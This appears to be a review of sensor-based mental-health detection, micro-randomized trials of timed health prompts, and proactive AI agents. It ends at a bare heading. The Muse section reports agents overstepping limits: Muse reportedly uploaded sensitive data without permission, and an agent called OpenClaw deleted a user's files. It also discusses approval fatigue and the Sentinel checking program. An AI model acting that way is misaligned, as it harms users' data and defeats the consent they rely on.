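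Researchers collected ten weeks of data every spring from 2018 to 2021 from a total of 497 students at a US university, some of whom took part more than once. A phone app recorded location, calls, screen use and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. Students also filled in weekly questionnaires, and about 47% of their answers indicated at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety.

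Xu and colleagues then rebuilt nine published depression detectors and compared them with nine methods designed to cope with unfamiliar data. They scored each by its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real cases it detected and the share of other cases it correctly cleared. A program that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The table shows the detector that did best within a single year, and Reorder, a method that first learns to put shuffled sensor data back in order:

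| Test | Best detector within one year | Reorder | Best of all 18 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same students, later in the same year | 69.1% | 62.6% | 69.1% |
| A year left out of the training data | 50.2% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Trained before the pandemic and tested after it began, or the reverse | 51.9% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| Same students, in different years | 49.4% | 57.3% | 57.3% |

The detector that performed best within one year did no better than chance in another. At 54.7%, Reorder would correctly classify about 109 students out of 100 with symptoms and 100 without, compared with 100 by chance.

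Part of the 69.1% may come from recognizing individual students rather than detecting depression. In that test, the software learned from the first 80% of each student's records and predicted the rest, so it could do well by identifying a student and repeating that student's usual result. Recognizing students is feasible, since a simple program trained on 50 days of data from each participant matched new data to the right one of 705 records (one per student per year) 46% of the time.

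Language models have since improved slightly on these results. In *TimeSRL*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small language model summarize two weeks of a student's data, then predict the student's questionnaire score from the summary alone. They trained the model by rewarding close predictions. On data from a year left out of training, its predictions of depression scores, which run from 0 to 6, were off by an average of 1.22 points, compared with 1.26 for Reorder and 1.34 for linear regression, a much older method. The same model made much larger errors before this training, so writing a summary did not help by itself.

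*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without training it on any sensor data. Four copies of the model looked for changes in a student's sleep, activity, movements and phone use, using summaries of published research. Other copies combined their findings and classified the student's symptoms as having improved, stayed the same or worsened over at least 50 days. On the GLOBEM data, balanced accuracy for depression was 57%, compared with 46% for the best conventional method and 33% for always giving the same answer. For anxiety it was 43%, one point above the best conventional methods.

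These results may overstate what the sensors contribute, because every method also received the student's earlier questionnaire score. A student who scored zero cannot improve, and one with an unusually high score will probably score lower next time, so the earlier score helps with prediction even without sensor data. Ji and colleagues' comparisons do not include a version that used the score alone. The conventional methods had only 290 examples to learn from. With 124 students in the test, chance could shift the system's accuracy by about nine percentage points either way.

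### Which errors more data can reduce

Software learns to predict the labels its designers give it, and those labels often measure something other than what users care about. GLOBEM's weekly depression label came from four questions, two of them about anxiety, and a student needed only 3 points out of 12 to be labeled depressed. More data will average out random variation in students' answers, but if the label measures the wrong thing, it will only make the software better at predicting that label.

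More data helps much more with differences between people, as long as it comes from a wide enough range of them. Khayami and colleagues tried software that had first learned general patterns of movement from UK Biobank wrist recordings of more than 100,000 adults, 45% of them 65 or older. The gap in scores between their younger and older groups shrank from 41 points to 12, and the younger group's score fell by only two points.

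The data also has to be of the right kind. Cai and colleagues found that extra labeled examples helped only a little, while extra unlabeled recordings helped consistently, but only if they showed the activities in the test. Even Zhang and colleagues saw smaller gains for some of their models beyond 12 million hours of data. If one person's stress score falls when most people's would rise, the software can't learn this from other people's recordings and has to ask that person.

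Behavior also changes over time. When the pandemic began, the students' daily step counts fell by nearly half, so a pattern that had suggested withdrawal in 2019 was normal for almost everyone in 2020. Developers can use data from more years to prepare software for changes like past ones, but not for a new kind of change, as the lockdowns were in 2020. They can retrain the software afterward, but only if people are still answering questionnaires.

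Some errors would remain even if nothing changed and everyone were alike, because different states can produce the same signal. Fan and colleagues describe two students who are both going out less, using their phones late at night and sleeping badly. One is becoming depressed and the other has exams. Suppose that 30 of every 100 students with this pattern are depressed. The software makes the fewest errors by classifying all 100 as not depressed, which is wrong for 30 of them. Data from a million more students would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not reduce the error rate.

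An exam timetable would help tell the two students apart, and so might a longer record, since the student with exams should recover when they end. Fan and colleagues hope the order of the changes will also help, for example whether a student stopped going out before or after their sleep got worse. But software that waits until exams end will identify the depressed student weeks late.

### Weak evidence about one person, useful evidence about many

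An inference too weak to rely on for one person may still be useful on average. In all four years of the GLOBEM data, students with more symptoms tended to sleep less and unlock their phones more at night. These correlations were only a little above 0.1 in size, but because they were in the same direction every year, they are unlikely to be due to chance.

A detector as accurate as Reorder adds very little information about an individual student. Suppose 47% of students have symptoms and the detector is equally accurate for those with and without them. A positive result raises the probability that a student has symptoms from 47% to 52%, and a negative result lowers it to 42%. By Horvitz's rule, the software should act differently based on the result only if its threshold for acting lies between 42% and 52%.

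The same detector could be used to compare large groups. If 60% of students at one university had symptoms and 40% at another, it would flag about 51% at the first and 49% at the second. Researchers would need roughly 11,000 students at each university to detect that difference reliably, and they would have to assume that the detector's error rates were the same at both. A larger sample averages out errors that vary from student to student, but not an error that affects everyone. For example, lockdowns reduced step counts in 2020, so a detector that used low step counts as a sign of depression would have shown a sharp rise even if nobody's mood had changed.

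Small improvements can also add up when software repeats an action that takes little effort. If a university sent 1,000 supportive messages to students flagged by the detector instead of students chosen at random, about 47 more messages would reach someone with symptoms. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the messages help those students.

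## Health prompts timed by sensors

A badly timed suggestion to take a short walk does little harm, so even a weak inference about someone's state might be good enough to time it. In what health researchers call a "just-in-time adaptive intervention", a phone or watch infers that a person needs support and can use it, then sends a prompt. The prompt might suggest a walk to someone who has been sitting all afternoon, or a breathing exercise to someone who has just quit smoking and seems stressed.

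*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) points out that an app people must open themselves helps only those who notice they need support and remember the app is there. A prompt requires neither, but it interrupts people, and someone who gets too many prompts may stop noticing them (habituation).

### How the software decides

The designers first choose the decision points, the times when the software could send a prompt. These may come a few times a day or every minute. At each one, the software checks whether the person is available, meaning that a prompt could reach them and would be safe, which rules out anyone who is driving.

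A decision rule then uses the sensor data to determine whether to send a prompt, and which one. The rule can be simple. The review *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Weight Management Among Adults With Excess Body Weight* covers a system called B-MOBILE, which prompts people to move for 3, 6 or 12 minutes after 30 minutes to two hours of inactivity.

The designers also choose a near-term outcome that they can measure soon after each decision point and expect to lead to the long-term result they want. In a heart-health program, this might be the number of steps a person takes in the next half hour.

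### Leaving each prompt to chance

Suppose that software sends a relaxation exercise whenever it infers that someone is stressed. If researchers compared the two hours after a prompt with the two hours after other moments, the exercise might look harmful, because people who are already stressed are more likely to be stressed later. A micro-randomized trial avoids this problem by repeating the following steps at every decision point:

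1. The software records the sensor data and what it infers from them.
2. If the person is unavailable, it sends nothing, and the researchers leave that moment out of the comparison.
3. If the person is available, it decides at random whether to send a prompt, using a probability that the researchers have set in advance.
4. It measures the near-term outcome, whether or not it sent a prompt.

Each participant may go through these steps hundreds of times. Since chance determines which moments get a prompt, moments with and without one should be alike on average in everything else, including things that no sensor measured. Researchers can then compare them separately for each state the software inferred, as in this invented example:

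| What the software inferred | Stressed in the next two hours, after a prompt | Stressed in the next two hours, after no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 50% | 60% |
| Not stressed | 19% | 20% |

Without a prompt, people were stressed later in 60% of the cases where the software had inferred stress and 20% of the others, so the inference is informative. The evidence that prompts help is the drop from 60% to 50% when the software had inferred stress. If the figure had stayed at 60% with a prompt, the inference would be just as accurate and the prompts would be useless. If prompts lowered the figure by five points whether or not the software had inferred stress, they would help, but there would be no reason to wait for stress before sending one.

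Mistaken inferences still affect the result. If only half the people the software classifies as stressed are stressed, and the exercise helps only stressed people, the trial will measure half the effect that a perfect stress detector would produce. Designers need to know this smaller effect because it is the one users would get. But if the effect is zero, the trial alone does not show whether the exercise or the detector failed.

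The results also apply only to moments when the researchers allowed prompts. Qian and colleagues note that a trial that never prompts people while they are driving can inform only programs that follow the same rule.

### HeartSteps

The first HeartSteps trial tested activity suggestions on 44 adults for six weeks. Each person had 210 decision points, five a day, at about the times of the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. At each one, the app randomly chose between a suggestion to walk for two to five minutes, an "anti-sedentary" suggestion to move briefly, and no suggestion. It adapted the suggestions to conditions such as the weather and the person's location.

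The app sent no suggestions to people who were driving, had just been exercising, had switched suggestions off or had no internet connection, according to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024). An activity tracker counted steps over the next 30 minutes, and the average was 253 when the app made no suggestion.

| Type of suggestion | Extra steps, six-week average | Extra steps at the start |
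|---|---|---|
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Either type | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |

*Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that walking suggestions clearly worked at first, but the researchers could no longer detect their effect by day 29. Anti-sedentary suggestions had no detectable effect by themselves, and the average effect of the two types together narrowly missed statistical significance.

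Fifty-nine steps is about half a minute of walking. Few people would get up for so short a walk, so the average probably combines some longer walks with many ignored suggestions. If following a suggestion added 350 steps, people followed about one in six.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020), an earlier paper on how to analyze such trials, says the effect should shrink if people get used to the suggestions or find them a burden. Sending fewer suggestions might help people who have stopped noticing them, while people who are bored with the same advice may need different suggestions. Either problem could explain the decline in HeartSteps, but people could also have made a special effort at the start because they had just joined a study.

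### Software that learns when to hold back

HeartSteps II, a year-long trial with 96 overweight but otherwise healthy adults, used a learning algorithm to adjust how often it sent walking suggestions. The trial's protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, explains that the algorithm analyzed each participant's responses every night and updated the probability of sending a suggestion the next day. If someone responded well to suggestions on weekend mornings but ignored them at work, the algorithm made them more likely on weekend mornings and less likely at work. If someone stopped responding, it sent fewer suggestions to give them a break.

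Under Horvitz's rule, habituation raises the action threshold because it reduces the gain from a prompt. The HeartSteps II algorithm can learn this effect from people's behavior, so no one has to estimate it beforehand. It also has better evidence than the Nest thermostat, which learned from what its owners did. HeartSteps II continued to decide partly at random whether to send each suggestion, so there were always some similar moments without a suggestion for comparison.

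It is harder to establish whether this kept people walking for a year. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* models data from only ten of the trial's participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data was missing. People who keep wearing a tracker and answering questions for a year are probably the least likely to have tired of the suggestions. To measure what the learning adds, researchers would need to compare it with a fixed schedule that sends the same number of suggestions.

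### Stress and quitting smoking

Stress often leads people who have quit smoking to start again. Battalio, Conroy and colleagues (2021) suspected that stress also makes people less able to take in advice, so people may be least able to use a prompt when they most need one. Their paper, *Sense2Stop*, describes a micro-randomized trial designed to prompt smokers to do a stress-management exercise both when they seemed stressed and when they did not.

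Participants wore a chest band that measured heartbeat and breathing, and a motion sensor on each wrist, for four days before quitting and ten days after. Software on a phone classified each minute as probably stressed or probably not. Its classifications matched people's own reports only moderately well in daily life, with typical F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.72 in three earlier studies. Exercise also speeds up the heart, so the software discarded any episode in which the person was moving, or the sensors were working badly, for more than half the time.

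The phone sent no prompts while the person was driving, within ten minutes of a survey, or within an hour of the last prompt. It sent about three a day on average, half of them during apparent stress, until the participant smoked again. Without this balance, chance might put too few prompts in the less common state to measure their effect there. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) sets out the statistics for such a trial.

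The main results do not seem to be public. Northwestern University's *Sense2Stop* (2017), the trial's registry entry, shows that 75 people enrolled and that the trial ended in August 2019, but it lists no results. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation. The main outcome was stress over the next two hours as measured by the same software, which relies partly on breathing. Some of the exercises involved guided breathing, so they could change the measurement without making anyone feel calmer.

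Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, used the same stress and smoking detectors to time mindfulness exercises and encouraging messages for 38 people who were quitting. Despite extensive testing beforehand, the detectors rarely went off. The stress detector was too strict, and the smoking detector had the wrong settings for the wrist sensors' orientation. Of the surveys completed by participants in the main analysis, only 11, less than 2%, came after the software had detected stress or smoking.

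Vinci and colleagues left those 11 out and analyzed prompts sent when people seemed calm or were apparently not smoking. They included only the 16 participants who had worn the sensors and done the exercises most consistently. In the final week, their negative mood averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt and 2.07 without one. Craving did not change measurably.

This was the only significant result among nine outcomes in three periods. If the prompts did nothing, 27 independent comparisons at the researchers' significance threshold would still have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result. Because the detectors missed nearly all the moments they were supposed to find, the trial provides no evidence about whether moments of stress are a good time to send a prompt.

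### Waiting until someone is likely to reply

Other researchers have focused on receptivity, meaning whether someone can take in and use a prompt when it arrives. Mishra, Künzler and colleagues tested software that predicted receptivity, in *Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (2020). They gave 83 people Ally+, an iPhone app that encouraged them to walk more. Each conversation began with a greeting such as "Good morning", and the coaching followed only if the person replied.

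For each greeting, the app randomly chose whether to send it immediately or have software delay it until a quick reply seemed likely. One version of the software had been trained on data from 141 users of an earlier app and stayed the same throughout the three weeks. Another also learned from each participant's replies. Both used information such as the time of day, the battery level, whether the phone was unlocked and whether the person was moving. If the software found no good moment within 30 minutes, the app sent the greeting anyway.

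People replied within ten minutes to 28% of the greetings sent at random times, 39% of those timed by the fixed software, and 33% of those timed by the version that learned from individuals. The fixed software beat random timing despite poor results in tests on the earlier data, where its F1 score was 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Chance could explain the learning version's smaller gain. That version seemed to improve over time, but a programming fault had delayed its start, and it timed only 241 greetings.

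The 11-point gain is probably too high because the researchers counted greetings that went out after 30 minutes as sent at random times. They reasoned that half an hour after a random moment is also a random moment, but during each of those half hours the software had repeatedly predicted that the person would not reply. The app chose random timing and the fixed software equally often, yet 1,091 greetings counted as random and 691 as timed by the fixed software. If, for example, 200 of the fixed software's greetings ended up in the random group and people answered 20% of them quickly, counting them under the fixed software instead would reduce its gain to about five points.

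Mishra and colleagues also describe an earlier trial, by Morrison and others, in which stress-management messages timed by software got no more response than randomly timed ones. They attribute this to the choice of sensor data and the short time the software had to learn about each person.

A quick reply also doesn't mean that someone will go for a walk. In the pilot trial in *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Intervention for Improving Physical Activity in Adults*, participants agreed to the recommended activity for a third of the prompts and usually answered the rest with "not now, maybe later". In Ally+, a similar answer to the greeting would have counted as a success. No more than a quarter of the pilot's participants thought the timing was appropriate. Researchers can measure what people want more directly by asking them. *Exploring the Receptivity and Feasibility of Just-In-Time Support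 for Healthy Food Choices* asked participants after each prompt whether the time and place suited them.

Waiting for receptive moments could also mean that people get less help when they need it. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* (King, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that a system designed to time surveys well sent more of them when people were in a good mood. A stress program with the same tendency would send the fewest prompts when people felt worst. It might get more replies than a program that sent prompts at random times, but still help people less.

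### Choosing and writing the message

Software can also learn what to suggest. *Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) reports a trial in which people rated their stress on a seven-point scale before and after an exercise. Their ratings fell by an average of 0.64 points when software learned which exercise suited the person and situation, and by 0.39 points, about 60% as much, when it chose at random.

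In *Designing for the Moment*, Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues (2026) sent 22 people WhatsApp messages suggesting one-minute actions, such as stretching or planning a snack, without using sensors. Participants reported completing 82.5% of the actions over two weeks. That rate is high, but the participants were volunteers reporting their own behavior, and there was no comparison group.

Even one-minute actions sometimes came at the wrong time, needed more space or supplies than people had, or took too much mental effort. A phone could detect some of these obstacles, such as being on a train, but not others, such as a lack of healthy food at home. Hassanzadeh and colleagues let participants rewrite the messages, and suggest this as a simple way to personalize them without collecting more data.

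A language model could do the rewriting instead, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe research on personalizing prompts with generative AI as still emerging. A micro-randomized trial could test whether the model's wording changes what people do and whether they tire of its messages more slowly than standard ones. At each decision point, the software would choose at random between a message from the model, a standard message and no message.

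### Short-term outcomes and long-term health

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An argues that health programs can learn when to act because they have a validated near-term outcome to learn from, and that general-purpose AI assistants have nothing similar. But a program that learns from a near-term outcome will optimize for that outcome even when it differs from what people want.

HeartSteps measured a message's effect by counting steps over the next 30 minutes. Someone who walks after lunch because of a message may skip an evening walk, leaving the day's total unchanged. The 2024 reanalysis extended the period to an hour, which is still too short to detect a skipped evening walk. The extra steps would also have to continue for months to benefit the heart, but the first trial's effect faded within about four weeks.

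Some newer programs try to help people enjoy walking, since those who like it may need fewer reminders. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* describes a program that adds pictures of cute animals to some of its walking suggestions and measures people's feelings about walking as well as their steps. A new version of HeartSteps for heart patients has a similar aim, according to Decentrialz, a site that lists clinical trials. The three-month pilot will involve 60 people.

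A micro-randomized trial cannot directly measure how prompts affect long-term health, because every participant gets prompts at some moments and not at others. Measuring that effect requires a conventional trial, in which some people get the program and others do not. *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* reports such a trial of Quit Sense, an app that learns where its users tend to smoke and offers support in those situations. The trial randomly assigned 209 smokers to get either a text message referring them to a health service website or the same message plus an invitation to install the app.

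After six months, saliva tests confirmed that 11.5% of the people offered the app had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 2.9% of those who weren't. The difference is large, but it rests on about 15 confirmed quitters in total, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 percentage points. Only 39% of the saliva samples came back usable, and about 38% of the people offered the app used it for more than a week.

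The trial also compared the whole app with a website referral, so the app's advice may have helped people regardless of when it arrived. Battalio and colleagues planned to use both kinds of trial, first to find the best rule for sending prompts and then to test that rule against a fixed program or usual care. A trial to measure what the sensors contribute would need to send the comparison group the same prompts, equally often, at random times.

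## Language-model agents that offer help or act without being asked

HeartSteps only had to decide whether to suggest some activity at a given moment, and it could send only a limited number of messages. An assistant built on a language model can write a message about almost any situation and operate other software, so it has far more chances to help or annoy people. A proactive agent is an AI agent that offers help or acts without waiting for a request. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) describes agents that would listen in the background and, for example, schedule a meeting while colleagues were still discussing their calendars.

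### Smart glasses that look for chances to help

In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a proactive agent that runs on camera glasses, a phone and a separate computer. It might tell a wearer approaching a station when the next train is due, or compare online prices when they stop to look at headphones.

The phone's motion sensor, location receiver and microphone run continuously because they use little power. The camera uses much more, so ProAgent normally takes only one picture a minute. It takes one every five seconds when the wearer is moving or is near a place such as a shop, station or restaurant. If the software then finds nothing to help with, it slows the camera down again.

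ProAgent converts most of this information into text. It looks up the wearer's coordinates to find nearby places, reduces the motion readings to whether the wearer is moving, and transcribes speech. It adds a short history of recent situations and its own messages, along with statements the wearer wrote in advance, such as "I am price-sensitive". A small object-recognition program identifies the type of scene, such as shopping or travel, so that ProAgent can include only the statements relevant to it.

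The text and the latest picture go to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model first describes the scene, for example that the wearer is in a store looking at headphones and may be thinking of buying some. It then decides whether the wearer needs help. Yang and colleagues trained it to do this on examples that people had labeled with whether help was appropriate and which tools were needed. If the model decides to help, it can use any of 20 tools, including price lookup, public transit timetables and a knowledge search, and it writes a message based on the results.

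ProAgent withholds the message if successive pictures have little in common, on the assumption that the wearer is only passing by. It also withholds any message that closely resembles a recent one.

Without such checks, continuous monitoring can produce many unwanted messages even if the model is rarely wrong. At one picture every five seconds, the model makes 720 decisions an hour, so if it wrongly offered help in 1% of them, the wearer would get about seven unwanted messages an hour. When Yang and colleagues removed the two checks, the number of messages nearly doubled but the F1 score hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that score could easily have left the checks out.

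### How well ProAgent judged what people wanted

To test ProAgent, 20 volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of their daily lives in five cities. They then watched their recordings and marked when they would have wanted help, what kind, and how early or late it could have come. The acceptable period lasted 2.8 minutes on average, so ProAgent's response time of about 4.5 seconds was fast enough.

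Yang and colleagues compared ProAgent with five other systems they had assembled from earlier methods. ProAgent's accuracy about when to help was up to 27.7% higher, its false-detection rate up to 20.5% lower, and its missed-opportunity rate up to 9.2% lower. The other systems often offered help as soon as a product, menu or transit sign came into view. These figures only compare ProAgent with the alternatives, and a system can beat weak competitors while still sending many messages its users don't want.

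Whether something ProAgent did was a mistake sometimes depended on the wearer. It compared prices for cheap everyday goods when the wearer wanted this only for expensive things like electronics, and it gave bus times at stops the wearer rarely used. Wearers could correct it by talking to it. If someone said they didn't care about the buses at a particular stop, ProAgent stored this as a statement about that place. Such feedback lowered the false detection rate by 5.8%. Spoken feedback is much clearer evidence than a Nest thermostat got from someone turning a dial, because the wearer can say what was wrong and where the correction applies.

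When the 20 volunteers later rated ProAgent's messages, 85% were satisfied and willing to use the system in daily life, 75% found the messages useful, and 75% did not find them intrusive, while the other 25% were neutral. The software had produced these messages for recorded situations, so nobody had to read one while crossing a road or talking to a friend. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about how intrusive the glasses would be.

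Volunteers sometimes accepted help they had not marked as wanted, such as a reminder that they had been sitting for a long time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the volunteers had left some welcome help unmarked. It could also mean that people find a sensible suggestion hard to reject once they have seen it. In the Lumière experiments, volunteers took even bad advice seriously.

Many of the volunteers also disliked it when the other systems asked whether they needed help, and preferred to see the arrival time or the discount straight away. This goes against Bellotti and Edwards's advice to ask when in doubt, but skipping the question makes sense for information that takes a second to read, since reading the question takes just as long. An agent about to buy the headphones should still ask first.

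### When to join a conversation

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested timing separately from the ability to think of something useful. They had 89 people chat by text in groups of two to four to plan a trip or event or discuss a research topic. Afterward, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that would have helped, such as a bus fare. Each group member then marked the ideal moment for each message and the period when it would have been acceptable.

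The researchers gave the messages to 15 language models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic test, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to post the message, with no way to take it back. Another 56 people, who had not been in the chats, did the same task.

| Who placed the message | At someone's ideal moment | Within someone's acceptable period |
|---|---|---|
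| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| People, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Models that could see the next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models that could see the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Models deciding live posted 46.4% of their messages before anyone in the group would have wanted them, and 1.0% too late. The people posted 39.7% of theirs too early.

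The gap between models and people is less certain than it looks, because the people placed only 192 messages and chance could shift their percentages by six or seven points either way. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, also found an ideal moment more often than people did, 32.8% of the time compared with 23.7%. The benchmark provides much stronger evidence that both models and people most often err by speaking too early.

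Part of the explanation is that anyone who decides turn by turn whether to speak has many chances to speak too early. If a message becomes welcome only after 20 turns, and a model has a 5% chance of posting it at each of them, the model will post too early 64% of the time. An agent in a real group chat would have the same problem, because it cannot take back a message that users have already read.

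The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. It justified posting only by the message's relevance to the current turn in 92.8% of cases, and explicitly considered waiting in 0.14%. An instruction to compare posting now with posting later might therefore help, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. Access to five more turns made little difference, so the models may also need a better sense of where a conversation is going.

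The benchmark tests when to speak much more than whether to speak. People wrote every message because they thought it would have helped, and only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should not appear at all. An agent that wrote its own messages would probably produce many more unwanted ones. The right moment also depends partly on personal preference, since one participant's ideal moment matched another's only about 41% of the time.

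*FLUID* (2026) makes a similar allowance for help with practical tasks. It counts help as timely from the first sign of need until the help stops being useful, and gives more credit at some moments in that period than at others. Scoring only hits and misses would give a prompt answer the same credit as one that came almost too late to be useful.

### A car that leaves some things unsaid

Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, studied whether passengers would prefer an assistant that spoke less. They put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in a virtual-reality simulation of a driverless car. In one set of rides, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it announced some events immediately, waited 20 seconds to announce others, and left the rest unmentioned. After each event, the passengers rated how much the car had interrupted them and how useful its communication was, on scales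 from 1 to 7:

| Event | What the passenger was doing | What the selective car did | Interruption: always / selective | Usefulness: always / selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Said nothing | 3.7 / 1.5 | 4.7 / 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Said nothing | 3.9 / 1.6 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | A phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.9 / 2.5 | 5.9 / 5.9 |
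| Later arrival time | A phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.0 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.3 / 2.5 | 5.1 / 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Said nothing | 4.4 / 2.2 | 3.6 / 2.4 |

Waiting worked best, making the announcements feel much less like interruptions with no measurable loss of usefulness. Iqbal and Bailey's students had also found notifications less frustrating when the software delayed them until a pause in their work. The passengers watching a video had no natural break but still preferred the delayed announcement, so something besides a well-chosen pause must have helped.

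Silence is harder to judge. It lowered the interruption ratings, but people can hardly rate a message as useful if they never got it. Some passengers also wanted to hear that the car had noticed the pedestrian. One explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Average trust was almost identical for the two cars, 4.95 and 4.96, but people who already trusted driverless cars tended to favor the selective one, while people who did not tended to favor the one that announced everything.

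Hamid and colleagues, not an AI model, chose all six responses in advance, knowing what would happen and what the passenger would be doing. The study therefore tests whether people like selective speech when the system has perfect information. A real car would have to infer whether its passenger had seen the pedestrian, and it would sometimes stay silent when the passenger had not seen them.

### Letting people correct the timing

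Users can also train an agent's timing as they use it. *Tap-to-Adapt* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) describes a voice assistant that needs no wake word. Five times a second, it uses the last 15 seconds of sound to estimate the probability that the user wants a reply, and it replies if this exceeds 50%. The user taps the screen to stop it if it speaks at the wrong time, or to start it if it fails to speak, and the software learns from every tap.

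Twenty people each used the assistant for 80 minutes, with regular breaks to chat with the experimenter so that the assistant could learn to stay out of conversations with other people. They tapped significantly less at the end than at the beginning. But they had also adapted their speaking speed and the length of their pauses to the assistant, so some of the improvement came from the users, just as Mozer had helped his heating system by going home on time.

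Some participants stopped talking when the assistant broke in too early, and waited for it to finish. He and colleagues also built a dataset for training future models, in which they treated any reply the user did not interrupt as well timed. Under that rule, a reply that came too early would count as well timed if the user waited for it to finish, as these participants did. The 50% threshold also makes sense only if speaking out of turn is exactly as bad as failing to answer, which is unlikely to be true for everyone.

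*Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent for meetings that could raise a virtual hand and wait for permission to speak. Participants' average rating for "not intrusive" was 3.57 when it spoke without asking and 4.70 when it raised its hand. The researchers always tested the virtual hand second, so part of the improvement may have come from people getting used to the agent. Still, a raised hand seems a good compromise for a meeting, because people can notice it without stopping the conversation and ignore it without having to say no.

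### Meta's Muse

The best-documented consumer product of this kind in 2026 is Muse, which Meta launched in the United States on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that people talk to in its own app or in WhatsApp. It runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, with a web browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app.

Muse gets most of its information from what people write and store, through conversations and whichever accounts they connect. These accounts can include email and calendars, and SiliconANGLE points out that Meta is asking for far more personal information than it can get through Facebook and Instagram. Meta's examples of unprompted help include turning a recipe video that someone saved on Instagram into a grocery list and suggesting a menu for their dinner party. Once given a goal, Muse also works toward it on its own, for example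 by filling in forms or negotiating a lower bill.

Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to do on the internet and can allow it, block it or refer it to the user. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can review a record of what it has done and plans to do. That record provides some of the intelligibility that the first Nest thermostat lacked.

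Meta also plans to put Muse on its smart glasses, which have a camera, microphones and speakers. On September 23, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Coming To Its AI Glasses* (Shanklin, 2026) gave the example of having Muse book a flight while the wearer is jogging. That sounds like a spoken request rather than a need the agent infers from what the camera sees. Meta announced in 2025 that it wanted the assistant on its glasses to be always available without a wake word, but at the time people could use its continuous mode for only an hour or two. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg describes a more ambitious goal, an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives him feedback.

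Reports of errors appeared almost immediately. NDTV cites internal posts, seen by Reuters, in which Meta employees testing Muse said it had uploaded sensitive information without permission and disconnected without explanation. Meta did not comment. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a Meta employee had earlier given a different agent, OpenClaw, access to her email, and it deleted files from her computer. These reports show that an agent's mistakes can be much harder to reverse than a wrong entry in LookOut's calendar, which the user could correct before saving. They do not establish how common such mistakes are.

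Muse also affects people who don't use it. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. If thousands of agents kept trying to book the same few tables, people who booked for themselves would lose out, just as false crash calls harm people who never chose to use crash detection.

### When people approve everything

Approval requests protect users only if users read them. Meta's executives told Axios they knew that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. So once the user has authorized lower-risk tasks, Muse carries them out without asking.

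Techlicious reports that people using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission, and that Anthropic sees a danger of "approval fatigue". A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If 7 of every 100 requests are bad, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 93, and so will someone who rejects 7 at random without reading, but the second person will approve six or seven of the bad ones. A company could tell the two apart by inserting a few harmless but obviously wrong requests and counting how many each person approves.

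The Portland couple's Echo treated them as having approved its action, but they did not know it had asked them a question. Someone who taps "approve" out of habit knows there is a request, but can still approve an action they don't want. People would probably pay more attention to requests if agents made fewer of them and asked only before actions that are hard to undo.

### Programming agents that start by themselves

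Several companies also sell programming agents that begin work without a new request. Cursor Automations, Anthropic's Claude Code Routines and Google's Jules can start at a set time, and some can also start after an event such as a change to a project's code. Bui and Evangelopoulos classify these as "scheduled" agents because a person chose the trigger in advance. The IF-THEN rules that Schilit and colleagues wrote in 1994 also had preset triggers, but in these agents a language model determines what to do after the trigger.

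Bui and Evangelopoulos want agents to decide when something deserves a programmer's attention, and to treat staying silent as an option. They compared five deployed agents, and none is documented as having this option. They found partial evidence that one of them, Cursor Automations, changes what it shows people based on their reactions, and no such evidence for the other four.

There is some evidence that programmers would welcome such judgment. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a study of 65 people in which 90% preferred an assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for a version that was always present.

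### Has recent research forgotten the cost of interruption?

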